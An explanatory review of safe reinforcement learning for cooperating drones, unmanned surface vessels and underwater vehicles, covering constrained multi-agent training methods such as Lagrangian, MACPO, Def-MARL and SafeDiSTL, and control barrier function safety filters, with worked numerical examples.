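# Safe reinforcement learning for cooperating drones and unmanned vessels

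## The vehicles, their tasks and what "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of building a controller by trial and error. A program tries out commands, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use it to steer teams of drones, unmanned boats and underwater vehicles that work together, for instance to search a stretch of water or lift a load too heavy for any one of them. A controller trained this way may do its job well and still occasionally steer one vehicle into another, since trial and error alone doesn't rule out collisions. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that aims to prevent them, or at least make them rare. Its methods differ greatly in how strong a guarantee they give.

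The vehicles fall into four main kinds. A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. It can stop and hover in mid-air or move sideways, but one battery lasts only 15 to 25 minutes, according to *A Bi-directional Adaptive Framework for Agile UAV Landing* (2026). A fixed-wing drone flies like an aeroplane and stays up far longer, but it must keep moving forward to stay in the air, so it cannot stop when something goes wrong. An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat with nobody aboard. It can cut its motor, but wind and current still move it. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) works below the surface, where satellite positioning and ordinary radio signals do not reach it.

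### Four tasks and what failure costs in them

In search and rescue, someone can die because a boat hits them or because the team arrives too late. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes river trials of a version of this task, with four or eight real USVs and simulated swimmers in an area of 100 by 60 metres. The eight-boat teams reached 36 to 40 of the 40 swimmers within five minutes. They had no collisions, but over six runs boats came within eight metres of each other 29 times, including nine times closer than four metres.

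At sea, such boats would encounter ships, which respond slowly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets limits for ships of 100 metres or more in its *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*. In calm, deep water, such a ship should be able to reverse its heading within a width of five ship lengths and, with engines full astern, stop within 15 ship lengths. For a 350-metre container ship, the stopping limit is a little over five kilometres, as the German flag administration calculates in Deutsche Flagge's *How long does it take for a large ship to come to a stop?* Ships can stop in less than this. CNN gives about 1.8 miles (2.9 kilometres) and 14 to 16 minutes for a container ship at top speed. Turning through just 20 degrees may take a cargo ship a minute or more, according to The Contact Patch, an online text on how vehicles move. A controller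 for such a ship has to start a manoeuvre minutes ahead, because once a danger is close, there may be no command that avoids it.

In surveying and monitoring, failure usually means losing a vehicle or missing some data. In *Multi-AUV Trajectory Learning for Sustainable Underwater IoT with Acoustic Energy Transfer*, Melki, Shehab and Alouini (2026) trained a controller that sends several AUVs around a network of underwater sensors to collect readings before they go out of date. Seawater limits how the vehicles can communicate. It absorbs radio and light within tens of metres, so they use sound, which travels at 1.5 kilometres per second and carries between 1 and 10 kilobits per second, according to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026).

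Working fleets can get much less. The AUVs in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) pass 30 bytes every four seconds, and a lead vehicle polls the others one at a time so that their messages do not collide. If each report fills one such slot, a fleet of eight needs about half a minute for every vehicle to report. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels nearly 50 metres in that time.

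When several drones carry a shared load on cables, one drone's movement swings the load, which then pulls on the others. A failure can drop the load on whatever is below and bring down the whole team. Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, flew three 0.6-kilogram drones carrying a 1.4-kilogram basket. When they switched one drone off in flight, it hung beneath the basket, and the two still flying had to carry its weight too.

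Drones also work from vessels. The drone adds height and speed to the boat's endurance, and can recharge on its deck. One such pair assessed structural damage after Hurricane Wilma (*CurviTrack*, 2025). The two have to plan their paths together. In the inspection task of *ISAC Empowered Air-Sea Collaborative System* (2025), the drone must fly close to its targets while a much slower boat, pushed by currents, stays near enough to keep the radio link. The drone also has to land before its battery runs out, on a deck that waves keep tilting. It can slide off, and its controller may respond to the unexpected tilt in a way that makes things worse. A failed landing can destroy the drone and injure people on the deck.

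### Learning by trial and error

In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) trained teams of palm-sized drones to carry a load past obstacles. Their set-up is a useful example for introducing the basic terms.

The state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment. For Choi and colleagues, it consists of the position and velocity of every drone, the position, heading and motion of the load, and the place where the load should go. An observation is the part of the state that a single drone receives. Each drone receives its own motion, the load's motion and the goal, detects obstacles up to half a metre away with a simulated laser scanner, and exchanges data with neighbours within a quarter of a metre. An action is a command, here a horizontal acceleration set ten times a second. The reward is the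 number that scores each step. Choi and colleagues subtract points for the load's distance from its target, for the error in its heading, and for forceful or jerky commands, so the best possible total is zero. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and in all the learned controllers described here it is a neural network.

Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The program runs the policy many times, compares the total reward that followed each action with the total it had predicted, and changes the network to make actions that did better than predicted more probable. It repeats this process a very large number of times.

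Exploration, in which the program tries commands to learn what they do, is dangerous. The program has to issue a bad command to find out that it is bad, and near an obstacle it finds out by crashing. Training this way on real drones would be impractical. For one comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained each policy for a billion steps. Their real drones execute 100 commands a second, so a billion steps would take 116 days of flight and more than 8,000 batteries. Both groups therefore trained in simulation, one for 12 hours and the other for 17, and copied the finished policy onto the drones.

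### Why not plan ahead, or write the rules by hand?

The main alternative is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of how the vehicles move. At each step it searches for the sequence of commands that performs best over a short period ahead without breaking any stated limit. It carries out only the first command, measures where the vehicles are, and searches again. Unlike a plain learned policy, MPC includes limits on position or thrust directly in the search, and some versions guarantee that these limits hold under every disturbance up to a known size, as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains.

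The search takes time, however, and a central MPC has to plan for the whole team at once. Zeng and colleagues ran both kinds of controller on the same small onboard computer. MPC needed 78 milliseconds per decision for three drones, 174 for five and 267 for six, or about 50% more for each added drone. It was meant to make a decision every 100 milliseconds, so it was already too slow for five drones. The learned policy took 6 milliseconds regardless of team size, because each drone runs its own copy. A central MPC also needs up-to-date data on every vehicle in one place, and an acoustic link that carries 30 bytes every four seconds is too slow to provide it.

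MPC was more accurate than the learned policy. When moving a load to a new pose, its average position error was 0.45 metres against the policy's 0.52, and it arrived in 6.8 seconds against 8.4. On a figure-of-eight course, which the policy had not been trained on, the errors were 0.10 metres for MPC and 0.82 for the policy. These comparisons are somewhat biased towards MPC, because it received a whole path to follow and the policy received only a target. Still, the case for learning rests on computing time, team size and poor communication. For three vehicles with a good link and a decent computer, there seems little reason to give up MPC's explicit limits.

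Hand-written rules can be hard to beat. In the river trials, the baseline rule steered each boat towards the average position of all the swimmers in sensor range, at one metre per second. Gonzalez and colleagues compared it with neural networks from an evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole simulated missions and keeps and mutates the best networks. This is also trial and error, but it is not RL. In the three eight-boat trials, the rule reached 40, 39 and 36 swimmers in five minutes, and the networks reached 38, 36 and 37. The networks had one near miss under four metres against the rule's eight, but they had more encounters between four and eight metres, and more of their boats strayed out of the operating area. With so few runs, neither method is clearly better. In simulation, with eight other boats getting in the way, the networks made more rescues and had fewer near misses, so perhaps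 learning is more useful in crowded water.

### What changes when a whole team learns

Researchers call each vehicle in a learning team an agent. An agent observes only part of the state and can miss things that matter, such as a boat that has just passed behind a pier. Designers therefore give agents some memory. Zeng and colleagues feed each drone its last three observations, while Choi and colleagues use a network that carries information from one step to the next.

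A less obvious difficulty is that all the agents are learning at once, so behavior that was safe when one agent learned it can become unsafe as the others change. Suppose two boats keep meeting in a narrow channel. The first learns to hold its course because the second nearly always swerves. But the second is learning too, and it starts to swerve less often. If the first keeps holding its course, the boats may collide. A single agent learning in a fixed environment doesn't have this problem, because what it has learned about its surroundings stays true.

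The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second network called the critic receives the whole team's full state and predicts how much reward is still to come. The training program uses these predictions to work out whether an action helped. Since the critic's input includes what the other agents are doing, their changes of behaviour no longer look like random noise. After training, the engineers discard the critic, and each agent acts on its local observations alone. Zeng and colleagues also tried a critic that had only local observations, but learning fell well short and collapsed towards the end. Centralised training with decentralised execution suits poor communications. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes multi-agent RL as a prominent way to get underwater teams to coordinate. For boats, *Control of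 Marine Robots in the Era of Data-Driven Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in joint collision avoidance and in swarms with limited perception.

Acting on local observations can improve safety. The drones of Zeng and colleagues exchange no messages, and each acts only on its own state, the pose of the load and the target. When one of the three failed in flight, the other two kept control of the load. A comparison policy that received the state of all three drones began to oscillate and repeatedly slammed the failed drone into the ground. It depended on data from every drone, and the failed one was behaving in a way that had never occurred in training. The test took place in a laboratory where cameras tracked the load precisely, and the policy does not avoid obstacles, so it is not yet ready for a building site.

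### Three strengths of safety claim

"Safe" in the title of a paper can stand for quite different claims. Brunke and colleagues sort them into three levels.

The weakest claim is that violations are few on average. Under this kind of soft constraint, the designer penalises unsafe events or limits their average number per run, but any single run may still go wrong. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a soft limit on the number of crashes per run with a hard requirement that a robot never hits a pedestrian. An average limit of one collision in ten missions would allow a team that never crashes in calm weather to crash on every windy day, as long as no more than one day in ten is windy. Soft constraints are attractive because they need no model of the vehicle. The agent learns the safety requirement from experience, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement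 Learning* (2022) points out. It can therefore take unsafe actions while it is learning.

A stronger claim is that each limit holds with at least a stated probability, say 99.9 per cent. In the definition of Brunke and colleagues, this probability applies to a single time step. A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 12,000 in a 20-minute flight, so 99.9 per cent per step still allows about a dozen violations in each flight.

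The strongest safety claim is a hard constraint, which means that no violation ever happens under stated assumptions about how the vehicles move, how large the disturbances get and what the sensors provide. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints are the right choice where one violation would be catastrophic, but they require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. The review recommends soft constraints while the policy trains and, in operation, a safety filter that checks each command and changes it if it would lead to danger.

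Choi and colleagues prove that their drones respect every safety limit at all times, provided two main conditions hold. The drones must never stray from their commanded positions by more than a known distance, and the policy must keep to slightly stricter limits at every decision to leave room for that straying. The proof is short and convincing, but training does not ensure that the policy meets the second condition. In simulation with five drones, only 76.2 per cent of agents stayed within all limits for a whole run. These limits also cover the load and the cables, so a violation is not necessarily a crash. The figure fell to 61.4 per cent when 5 per cent of messages went missing, and to 52.6 per cent with strong noise in the laser scanner. On real hardware, three-drone teams completed all ten test scenarios, which is encouraging, but there were far too few flights to establish a rate.

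The river trials had the same problem. The boats carried a safety filter designed to keep them 13 metres apart even if the other boats moved in the worst possible way. They still came within eight metres of each other 29 times in the eight-boat runs. A plausible reason is that the filter's model of a boat leaves out inertia and current.

### Safe when, and at what price

A claim of safety may cover training, operation or both. If training takes place in a simulator, crashes there do no harm and only operation needs to be safe. If the vehicles go on learning in the real world, every exploratory command needs the same protection as a command on a mission. Safety in one period is also weak evidence of safety in the other. A policy may crash many times in simulation and still learn to operate safely. Another may avoid accidents in training only because a filter caught all its mistakes, so its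 behaviour without the filter is unknown. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, claim safety for both periods and want it at every moment of every run, since failures of such systems can kill people or damage the environment.

Avoiding collisions is also distinct from completing the task. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) requires agents to keep clear of obstacles and of one another, and separately requires each agent to eventually reach its goal, a property called liveness. A team that never leaves the dock avoids collisions but fails the liveness requirement. This is a practical concern because the simplest way to train a careful policy is to subtract a penalty for danger from the reward for progress, and a large enough penalty teaches the agents to hang back.

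A safety rate therefore means little without a completion rate. Choi and colleagues compared their policy with one trained on such a penalty. The two policies scored similarly on overall reward and safety, but Choi's brought the load within ten centimetres of its target 84 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the penalty-trained policy.

In a rescue, holding back also causes harm. Gonzalez and colleagues found that in their crowded simulation, once the networks were performing at their best, reaching more swimmers meant accepting more near misses. They trained the networks without the maritime right-of-way rules (the COLREGs) and added the rules afterwards with an adjustable weight, so the people running a mission can choose how much risk to accept without retraining the networks.

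## Training a team under a safety limit

A collision penalty in the reward works with any training algorithm, but its size determines how much time a drone must save to offset a given risk of crashing. Suppose a drone earns 1 point for every second it saves and loses 10 for a collision. A shortcut that saves one second and adds a 5 per cent chance of colliding gains 1 point and loses 0.5 on average, so training will favour it. With a penalty of 30, the same shortcut loses 1.5 points on average, so training will discourage it. But training will still favour a shortcut that saves two seconds at the same risk, because it gains 2 points. Whatever the penalty, a large enough time saving will outweigh the risk of a crash.

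### Drones racing at 13 metres per second

*Dashing for the Golden Snitch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses penalties to train drones to race through a series of waypoints. Each drone earns points for progress towards the next waypoint and 5 points for reaching it. It loses points for closing in on another drone, especially at high speed. It also loses 0.5 points for every hundredth of a second in a danger zone, which extends 50 per cent beyond the distance that counts as a collision, but the run continues. A tenth of a second in the zone cancels the 5 points for reaching a waypoint, even before counting the penalty for closing in.

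In simulation, pairs of drones rarely collided. They had no collisions on three of the five courses, and on the worst course they averaged 1.4 per 100 drone flights of three laps each. Teams of three flew more slowly but had between 7.2 and 24.5 collisions per 100 drone flights. On the figure-of-eight course, a lap took 2.6 seconds for a single drone, 3.4 for two drones and 4.0 for three. On the hardest course, all three drones finished in only 63.2 per cent of trials. Five drones on a different course, with much wider waypoints, had a collision rate of 5.9 per cent, and all five finished in 83.8 per cent of trials. Wang and colleagues call their collision rates low, which is fair for two drones but too favourable for three.

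Two real drones also flew in a room 5.5 metres square, at up to 13.65 metres per second. In a head-on test they never came closer than 0.35 metres. They had learned to pass each other closely rather than brake. One would expect this from the reward, since braking takes time and a near miss loses only a few points.

Wang and colleagues give results for one set of weights. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) compare several in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. In one task, three simulated agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. With a small penalty weight of 0.02, the team left one agent behind. With a weight of 0.5, the agents ignored the goals and only kept clear of danger. Across the other tasks, small weights generally led to frequent violations and large ones to poor performance, and no single weight worked well everywhere.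 A designer who relies on penalties therefore has to search for a new weight for each task, and can only find out what collision rate a weight produces by training the team and counting collisions.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A more natural approach would be to state how much danger is acceptable and let the training program work out the penalty for it. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) sets this out for teams as a constrained Markov game. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act at once, and the next state depends only on the present state and their actions. In the cooperative version, all agents share one reward. Each agent also has a safety cost, which counts or measures unsafe events and is kept separate from the reward.

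If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the team's rewards at successive steps, and C₀, C₁, C₂ are one agent's safety costs, the problem is to find the policies that

maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

while keeping, for every agent, the expected value of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ≤ d.

Here d is the agent's cost limit, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later events count less. An agent can have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. "Expected" means averaged over many runs, so this is a soft constraint.

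In this setup, an agent's cost at any moment depends on the state and its own action, but its total cost depends on what all the agents do. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone but disrupts traffic, which can endanger other cars later. Each agent therefore has to learn to stay within its own limit without pushing the others over theirs.

### The Lagrangian method

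The most common way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which puts a penalty back into the reward but adjusts the penalty's weight, called the multiplier (λ), during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty rate for violating the constraint.

Each round of training works as in ordinary RL, except that the program also estimates how much more safety cost followed each action than it had predicted. It subtracts λ times this excess cost from the excess reward and updates the policy on the result. It then updates the multiplier:

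new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. If the team's cost is above the limit, the price of danger goes up. If the cost is below the limit, the price falls, though never below zero. In principle, this settles at a price that is just high enough to keep the team within its limit.

In practice the Lagrange multiplier tends to oscillate, because it depends on accumulated past violations. Suppose a multiplier of 0.5 would be enough to keep the average safety cost at its limit of 0.01, and η is 0.2. While the average cost is 0.11, the multiplier rises by 0.02 per round. It keeps rising past 0.5 because the policy needs time to adapt and the cost is still too high. After another 25 rounds at this cost, it reaches 1.0 and the agents are far too cautious. But the cost can't be negative, so it can't be more than 0.01 below the limit, and the multiplier falls by at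 most 0.002 per round. It needs at least 250 rounds to get back to 0.5. If it then drops too far, the violations return.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised these swings as a familiar problem in control engineering. The standard update of the safety penalty works like a controller that responds only to the sum of past errors, which often overshoots. They added one term that responds to the current level of unsafe behaviour and another to how fast that level is changing. The penalty can then rise as soon as danger increases and fall soon after it passes. This reduced the swings and improved results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

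Oscillation remains a problem, however. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller for the multiplier that includes the earlier ones as special cases, but reports tests only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier, and proposes a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network can make the oscillation worse and can wrongly penalise safe states because they are close to dangerous ones, so the method needs extra corrections to keep training stable.

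Some methods keep a fixed penalty weight but apply it only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that switching the penalty on suddenly disturbs training. In their single-agent method, the policy receives a small bonus for staying within the limit. The bonus shrinks as the cost approaches the limit and turns smoothly into a penalty beyond it. It levels off deep inside the safe region, because otherwise the agent could collect reward by staying there and never attempting the task.

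### Updating the agents one at a time

Safety limits are harder to keep when all the agents learn at once. To check whether a change to one agent's policy is safe, the program uses data from runs in which the others followed their old policies. Those data are out of date if every agent's policy changes in the same round.

Gu and colleagues' main algorithm, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), deals with this by updating the agents one at a time, in an order chosen at random each round. The first agent gets the policy that most improves the team's estimated reward while keeping that agent's estimated safety cost within its limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the estimates are only reliable near the behaviour that produced the data. Each later agent is updated in the same way, but its update also accounts for the new policies of the agents before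 it. The agents take turns only for these training updates, and in operation they all act at the same time.

Gu and colleagues prove that an agent's expected cost after a training round is at most its old cost, plus the estimated effect of its own policy change, plus an amount that grows with how much every agent's policy has changed. So if each policy changes only a little, no agent can push another far over its limit. The algorithm also tightens the limits for agents updated later in the round, to allow for the changes earlier agents have already made. If the team starts within its limits, in theory it stays within them after every round and its expected reward never falls.

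The theorem applies to an idealised version of the algorithm, which checks how far a policy has moved in every possible state. This is impossible for a large problem, so the practical version uses an average over sampled states and simplified formulas for reward and cost. When it produces a policy that breaks the limit, it takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. The practical version therefore has no strict guarantee, and even the ideal version guarantees only that the average cost stays within the limit.

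The same paper introduces a multi-agent Lagrangian method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also updates agents in sequence but uses multipliers in place of strict limits. It is simpler and, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), needs less computing time on most difficult tasks. Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms, with different agents controlling different parts of the body. Both quickly reduced safety costs to zero or nearly zero, even from an unsafe starting policy. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. An algorithm with no safety limit earned at least as much reward as either on every task. These tests show that the methods can work, but parts of one robot's body differ greatly from separate vehicles that lose contact with one another.

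### What an average limit allows

Collisions can still happen when every trained agent stays within its limit. Suppose each collision counts as 1 toward the limit and ends the run. Without discounting, a limit of 0.01 would allow an average of one collision in a hundred runs. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, later collisions count less, so the limit can allow more than that.

A collision at step 200 has a discounted cost of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. If every collision happens at that step, the team can collide in 0.01 ÷ 0.134, or about 7.5 per cent, of runs and still satisfy the constraint. At ten decisions a second, step 200 comes 20 seconds into the mission. From step 459 onwards, after about 46 seconds, a collision has a discounted cost below 0.01, so every run could end in a collision and the team would still satisfy the constraint.

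Each agent has its own limit, so the total for a team can be even higher. If eight boats each hit a pier at step 200 in 7.5 per cent of runs, with no two doing so in the same run, about 60 per cent of runs include a collision. Discounting also lets a policy meet its limit by delaying collisions instead of reducing their number.

Removing discounting is an easy way to fix part of this problem. A limit of 0.01 then means that each agent averages at most one collision per hundred runs. But because the limit applies only to the average, all the collisions could still happen on windy days.

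Limits on averages suit some quantities better than others. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on a running total, such as a drone's energy use, from limits that must hold at every moment, such as those on collisions. A drone can make up for high energy use in one minute by using less in the next, but it can't make up for a crash. In the paper's framework for drone networks, a separate, non-learning layer handles collision avoidance, and the learned policy runs on top of it, allocating resources such as radio channels and transmission power.

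### Demanding no violations at all

Another answer is to set the limit to zero. If the average number of violations is zero, practically every run has none, so neither discounting nor averaging can hide any. But a zero limit breaks the Lagrangian method. The number of violations can never be below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease, and every violation during training raises it permanently. As the multiplier grows, the changes to the policy get larger and training becomes unstable.

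A slow multiplier can mask this. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published code for MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a step size of one ten-millionth, so the multiplier hardly moves from its starting value and is, in effect, a fixed penalty. When they raised the step size to 0.003, the multiplier responded, but training was less stable and this version performed worst on the tasks with three simulated vehicles.

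Their alternative, Def-MARL, uses a standard device from optimisation called the epigraph form. It treats the task as a cost to be kept low, such as distance from the goals added up over time, and introduces a budget for this cost, called z. It also measures the worst violation, meaning the largest violation by any agent at any moment of the run. For collisions, this could be the required separation minus the actual distance, which is positive when two vehicles are too close. The problem is then to find the smallest budget z for which some policy achieves

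max(worst violation, task cost − z) ≤ 0.

If the larger of the two numbers is zero or less, the team is within its budget and has never been unsafe. A brief violation late in the run counts as much as an early one.

During training, the program picks budgets at random and gives them to the policy as an extra input. It trains the policy to minimize the larger of two numbers, the worst safety violation and the overspend (the task cost minus the budget). A generous budget keeps the overspend below the violation, so training works on safety, while a tight budget pushes the overspend above it, so training works on the task. As a run proceeds, the program deducts the costs so far from the budget. Because the budget is subtracted from the task cost and doesn't multiply anything, a large budget doesn't produce the huge policy changes that a large multiplier does.

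In operation, each agent searches for the smallest budget at which its own network predicts no violation, and acts on it. A drone with open space ahead needs only a small budget and can concentrate on the task, while a drone close to an obstacle needs a larger one, which makes its policy more careful. In theory, agents in communication should compare their budgets and all use the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping this step made little difference, so they left it out of their main experiments.

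In tests on eight simulated tasks, with the same settings throughout, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed the tasks about as well as the least cautious ones. On the six tasks with simulated vehicles, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of agents stayed safe for the whole run. These were teams of three, so up to about 6 per cent of runs could have included an unsafe agent. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5 per cent of agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density, which leaves an average of two or three unsafe agents per run.

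The remaining violations come partly from errors in the network that predicts danger. An extra safety margin helps. On one task, raising the margin from zero to its maximum increased the safety rate from 93.4 to 100 per cent, but also increased the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee requires perfectly trained networks and that the method does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays. These are serious omissions for boats in a current or underwater vehicles with slow acoustic links.

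The researchers flew real palm-sized drones through a narrow corridor towards a set of goals. Teams of three succeeded from all 16 starting positions, and a team of seven succeeded in all nine of its tests. The drones learned to go through one at a time. Centralised MPC never completed the task. It tended to send the nearest drone to the goals and leave the others behind. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, centralised MPC succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs and a decentralised version in 62.5 per cent. When the decentralised version failed, drones entered one another's safety zones but didn't touch.

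In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. Def-MARL lost sight of the target for 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 for central MPC and 251 for decentralised MPC. Def-MARL and central MPC were safe in all 16 runs, and decentralised MPC in only seven. Def-MARL's learned teamwork is impressive, since the drones waited on either side of an obstacle and took turns watching the target. But 16 runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because a system with a true failure rate of 17 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing them all safely.

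### Who pays for a shared violation

So far, every violation has belonged to a particular agent. When several robots push or carry one load and it hits an obstacle, it's less clear which robot is at fault. Penalizing them all equally is simple, but it can discourage useful actions. Suppose three robots are pushing a package towards an obstacle, and one needs to push sideways while the other two keep it moving forward. If all three get the same penalty, the two whose forward push was useful learn to stop pushing, and the team may end up stuck in front of the obstacle.

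Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide the safety penalty among the agents according to each one's influence. They first write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "the package never touches an obstacle". A program can then calculate the margin by which a run met or broke the requirement.

The team receives a penalty only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the run, and the penalty equals the increase over the previous worst. If the package overlaps the forbidden zone by 1 centimetre, then 3, then 2, then 4, the penalties are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst overlap, 4. Zheng and colleagues don't discount these penalties, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

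The program works backwards through the simulated physics to calculate how much a small change in each agent's action would have altered the safety margin for the whole run. It then divides each penalty among the agents in proportion to these effects. Each agent's policy learns from its own share, while the multiplier depends on the team's total. The program can penalise an agent's collisions with its own surroundings separately, so that dividing the penalty for the package doesn't reduce the penalty for those collisions.

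Zheng and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots pushing a package around obstacles. The table shows the percentage of runs that were safe successes, meaning the robots got the package to its goal without breaking the safety requirement, averaged over six rounds of training. "Reward only" is a standard multi-agent algorithm with no safety limit.

| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
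|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward only | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 |

SafeDiSTL came first each time, but it still failed in nearly two thirds of runs with a single obstacle. With three obstacles, its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was smaller than the variation between training rounds, and it broke the safety requirement slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian did. MACPO's poor results are surprising because it succeeded in Gu and colleagues' own tests. One possible reason is that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each of the three robots, so each network had less data than the single network SafeDiSTL trained for all three.

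A fairer test of the central idea is to keep the shared network but penalise all the robots equally. With one obstacle, the best version of this achieved safe success in 5.6 per cent of runs, compared with 35.6 per cent for SafeDiSTL, so how the penalty is divided does seem to matter. With three obstacles, the equally penalised teams kept the package clear in up to 71 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for SafeDiSTL, but they almost never delivered it.

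The method measures how strongly an agent affected the safety margin but not in which direction, so a robot pulling the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share as one pushing it into the obstacle. It needs a simulator with differentiable physics, which is difficult when there is a lot of physical contact. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on real robots.

The second experiment is closer to what a fleet needs. Four simulated vehicles had to get past two barriers to a shared destination without breaking the chain of radio links between them. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9 per cent of runs, compared with 32.8 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.4 for MACPO. Its advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian came from reaching the destination more often, in 71.9 per cent of runs against 53.0. It was no better at keeping the vehicles connected, which it did in 54.7 per cent of runs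 against 56.6.

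## Correcting unsafe commands during operation

Even policies trained under a limit of zero violations, such as Def-MARL's, sometimes break it. A safety filter catches such mistakes during operation by checking every command before it reaches the motors. The filter passes on safe commands and replaces any that would lead to danger with the nearest command that keeps the vehicle safe.

The filter needs a model of how the vehicles move, but not of how the policy chooses its commands, so it can protect a neural network, a hand-written rule or a stranger's program. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes an arena at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers upload code to run on a swarm of 60-gram robots. A filter checks the commands more than 30 times a second, so that neither a bug nor a malicious user can drive the robots into one another. Users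 can bypass it only if their program does little or no damage in 50 simulated runs.

### Control barrier functions

The Robotarium's filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The states where h is zero or positive make up the safe set. For two boats, h can be the square of the distance between them minus the square of the minimum distance they must keep.

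The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ, the gain, is a positive number that the designer chooses. For h to count as a CBF, every state must offer at least one available command that meets this condition. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a more general version, in which another increasing function of h can replace γh as long as it is zero when h is zero. A constant gain is simpler, and recent work such as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses it.

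The condition keeps the vehicle in the safe set by limiting how fast it can approach the boundary, based on the remaining margin h. When h is large, it can fall quickly. Near zero, it can fall only slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all. In the worst case, h shrinks by the same fraction every second, so it approaches zero without going below it.

Ames and colleagues trace the idea to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a system stays in a set if h never falls at the boundary. An early version for controllers required that h never fall anywhere, so two boats a kilometre apart could never move closer together. The modern condition lets them approach but requires them to slow down as they get closer.

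To find the nearest safe command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_policy is the command the policy proposed, and u is the command the filter sends to the motors. For many vehicle models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command. The problem then has a squared objective and linear limits, so it is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) was an early paper to combine barrier functions with quadratic programs.

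### Two boats on a collision course

Suppose two boats 10 metres apart are heading straight for each other and must stay at least 5 metres apart. Then h is 10² − 5², or 75. With a gain of 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 37.5 per second. If the boats close at c metres per second, h falls by 2 × 10 × c, or 20c, per second. The closing speed can therefore be at most 37.5 ÷ 20, or 1.875 metres per second.

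If each boat's policy commands 2 metres per second, the closing speed would be 4 metres per second. The smallest total change that keeps the boats within the limit slows both equally, to about 0.94 metres per second each.

The closing-speed limit falls as the boats approach each other. They may close at up to 1.22 metres per second when they are 8 metres apart and 0.46 metres per second at 6 metres, but they may not close at all at 5 metres. If they close as fast as the filter permits, they are 5.9 metres apart after four seconds and 5.05 metres apart after ten.

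The filter also helps if something pushes the boats too close together. At 4 metres apart, h is −9 and the condition requires it to rise by at least 4.5 per second, so the boats must separate at 0.56 metres per second or more. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set.

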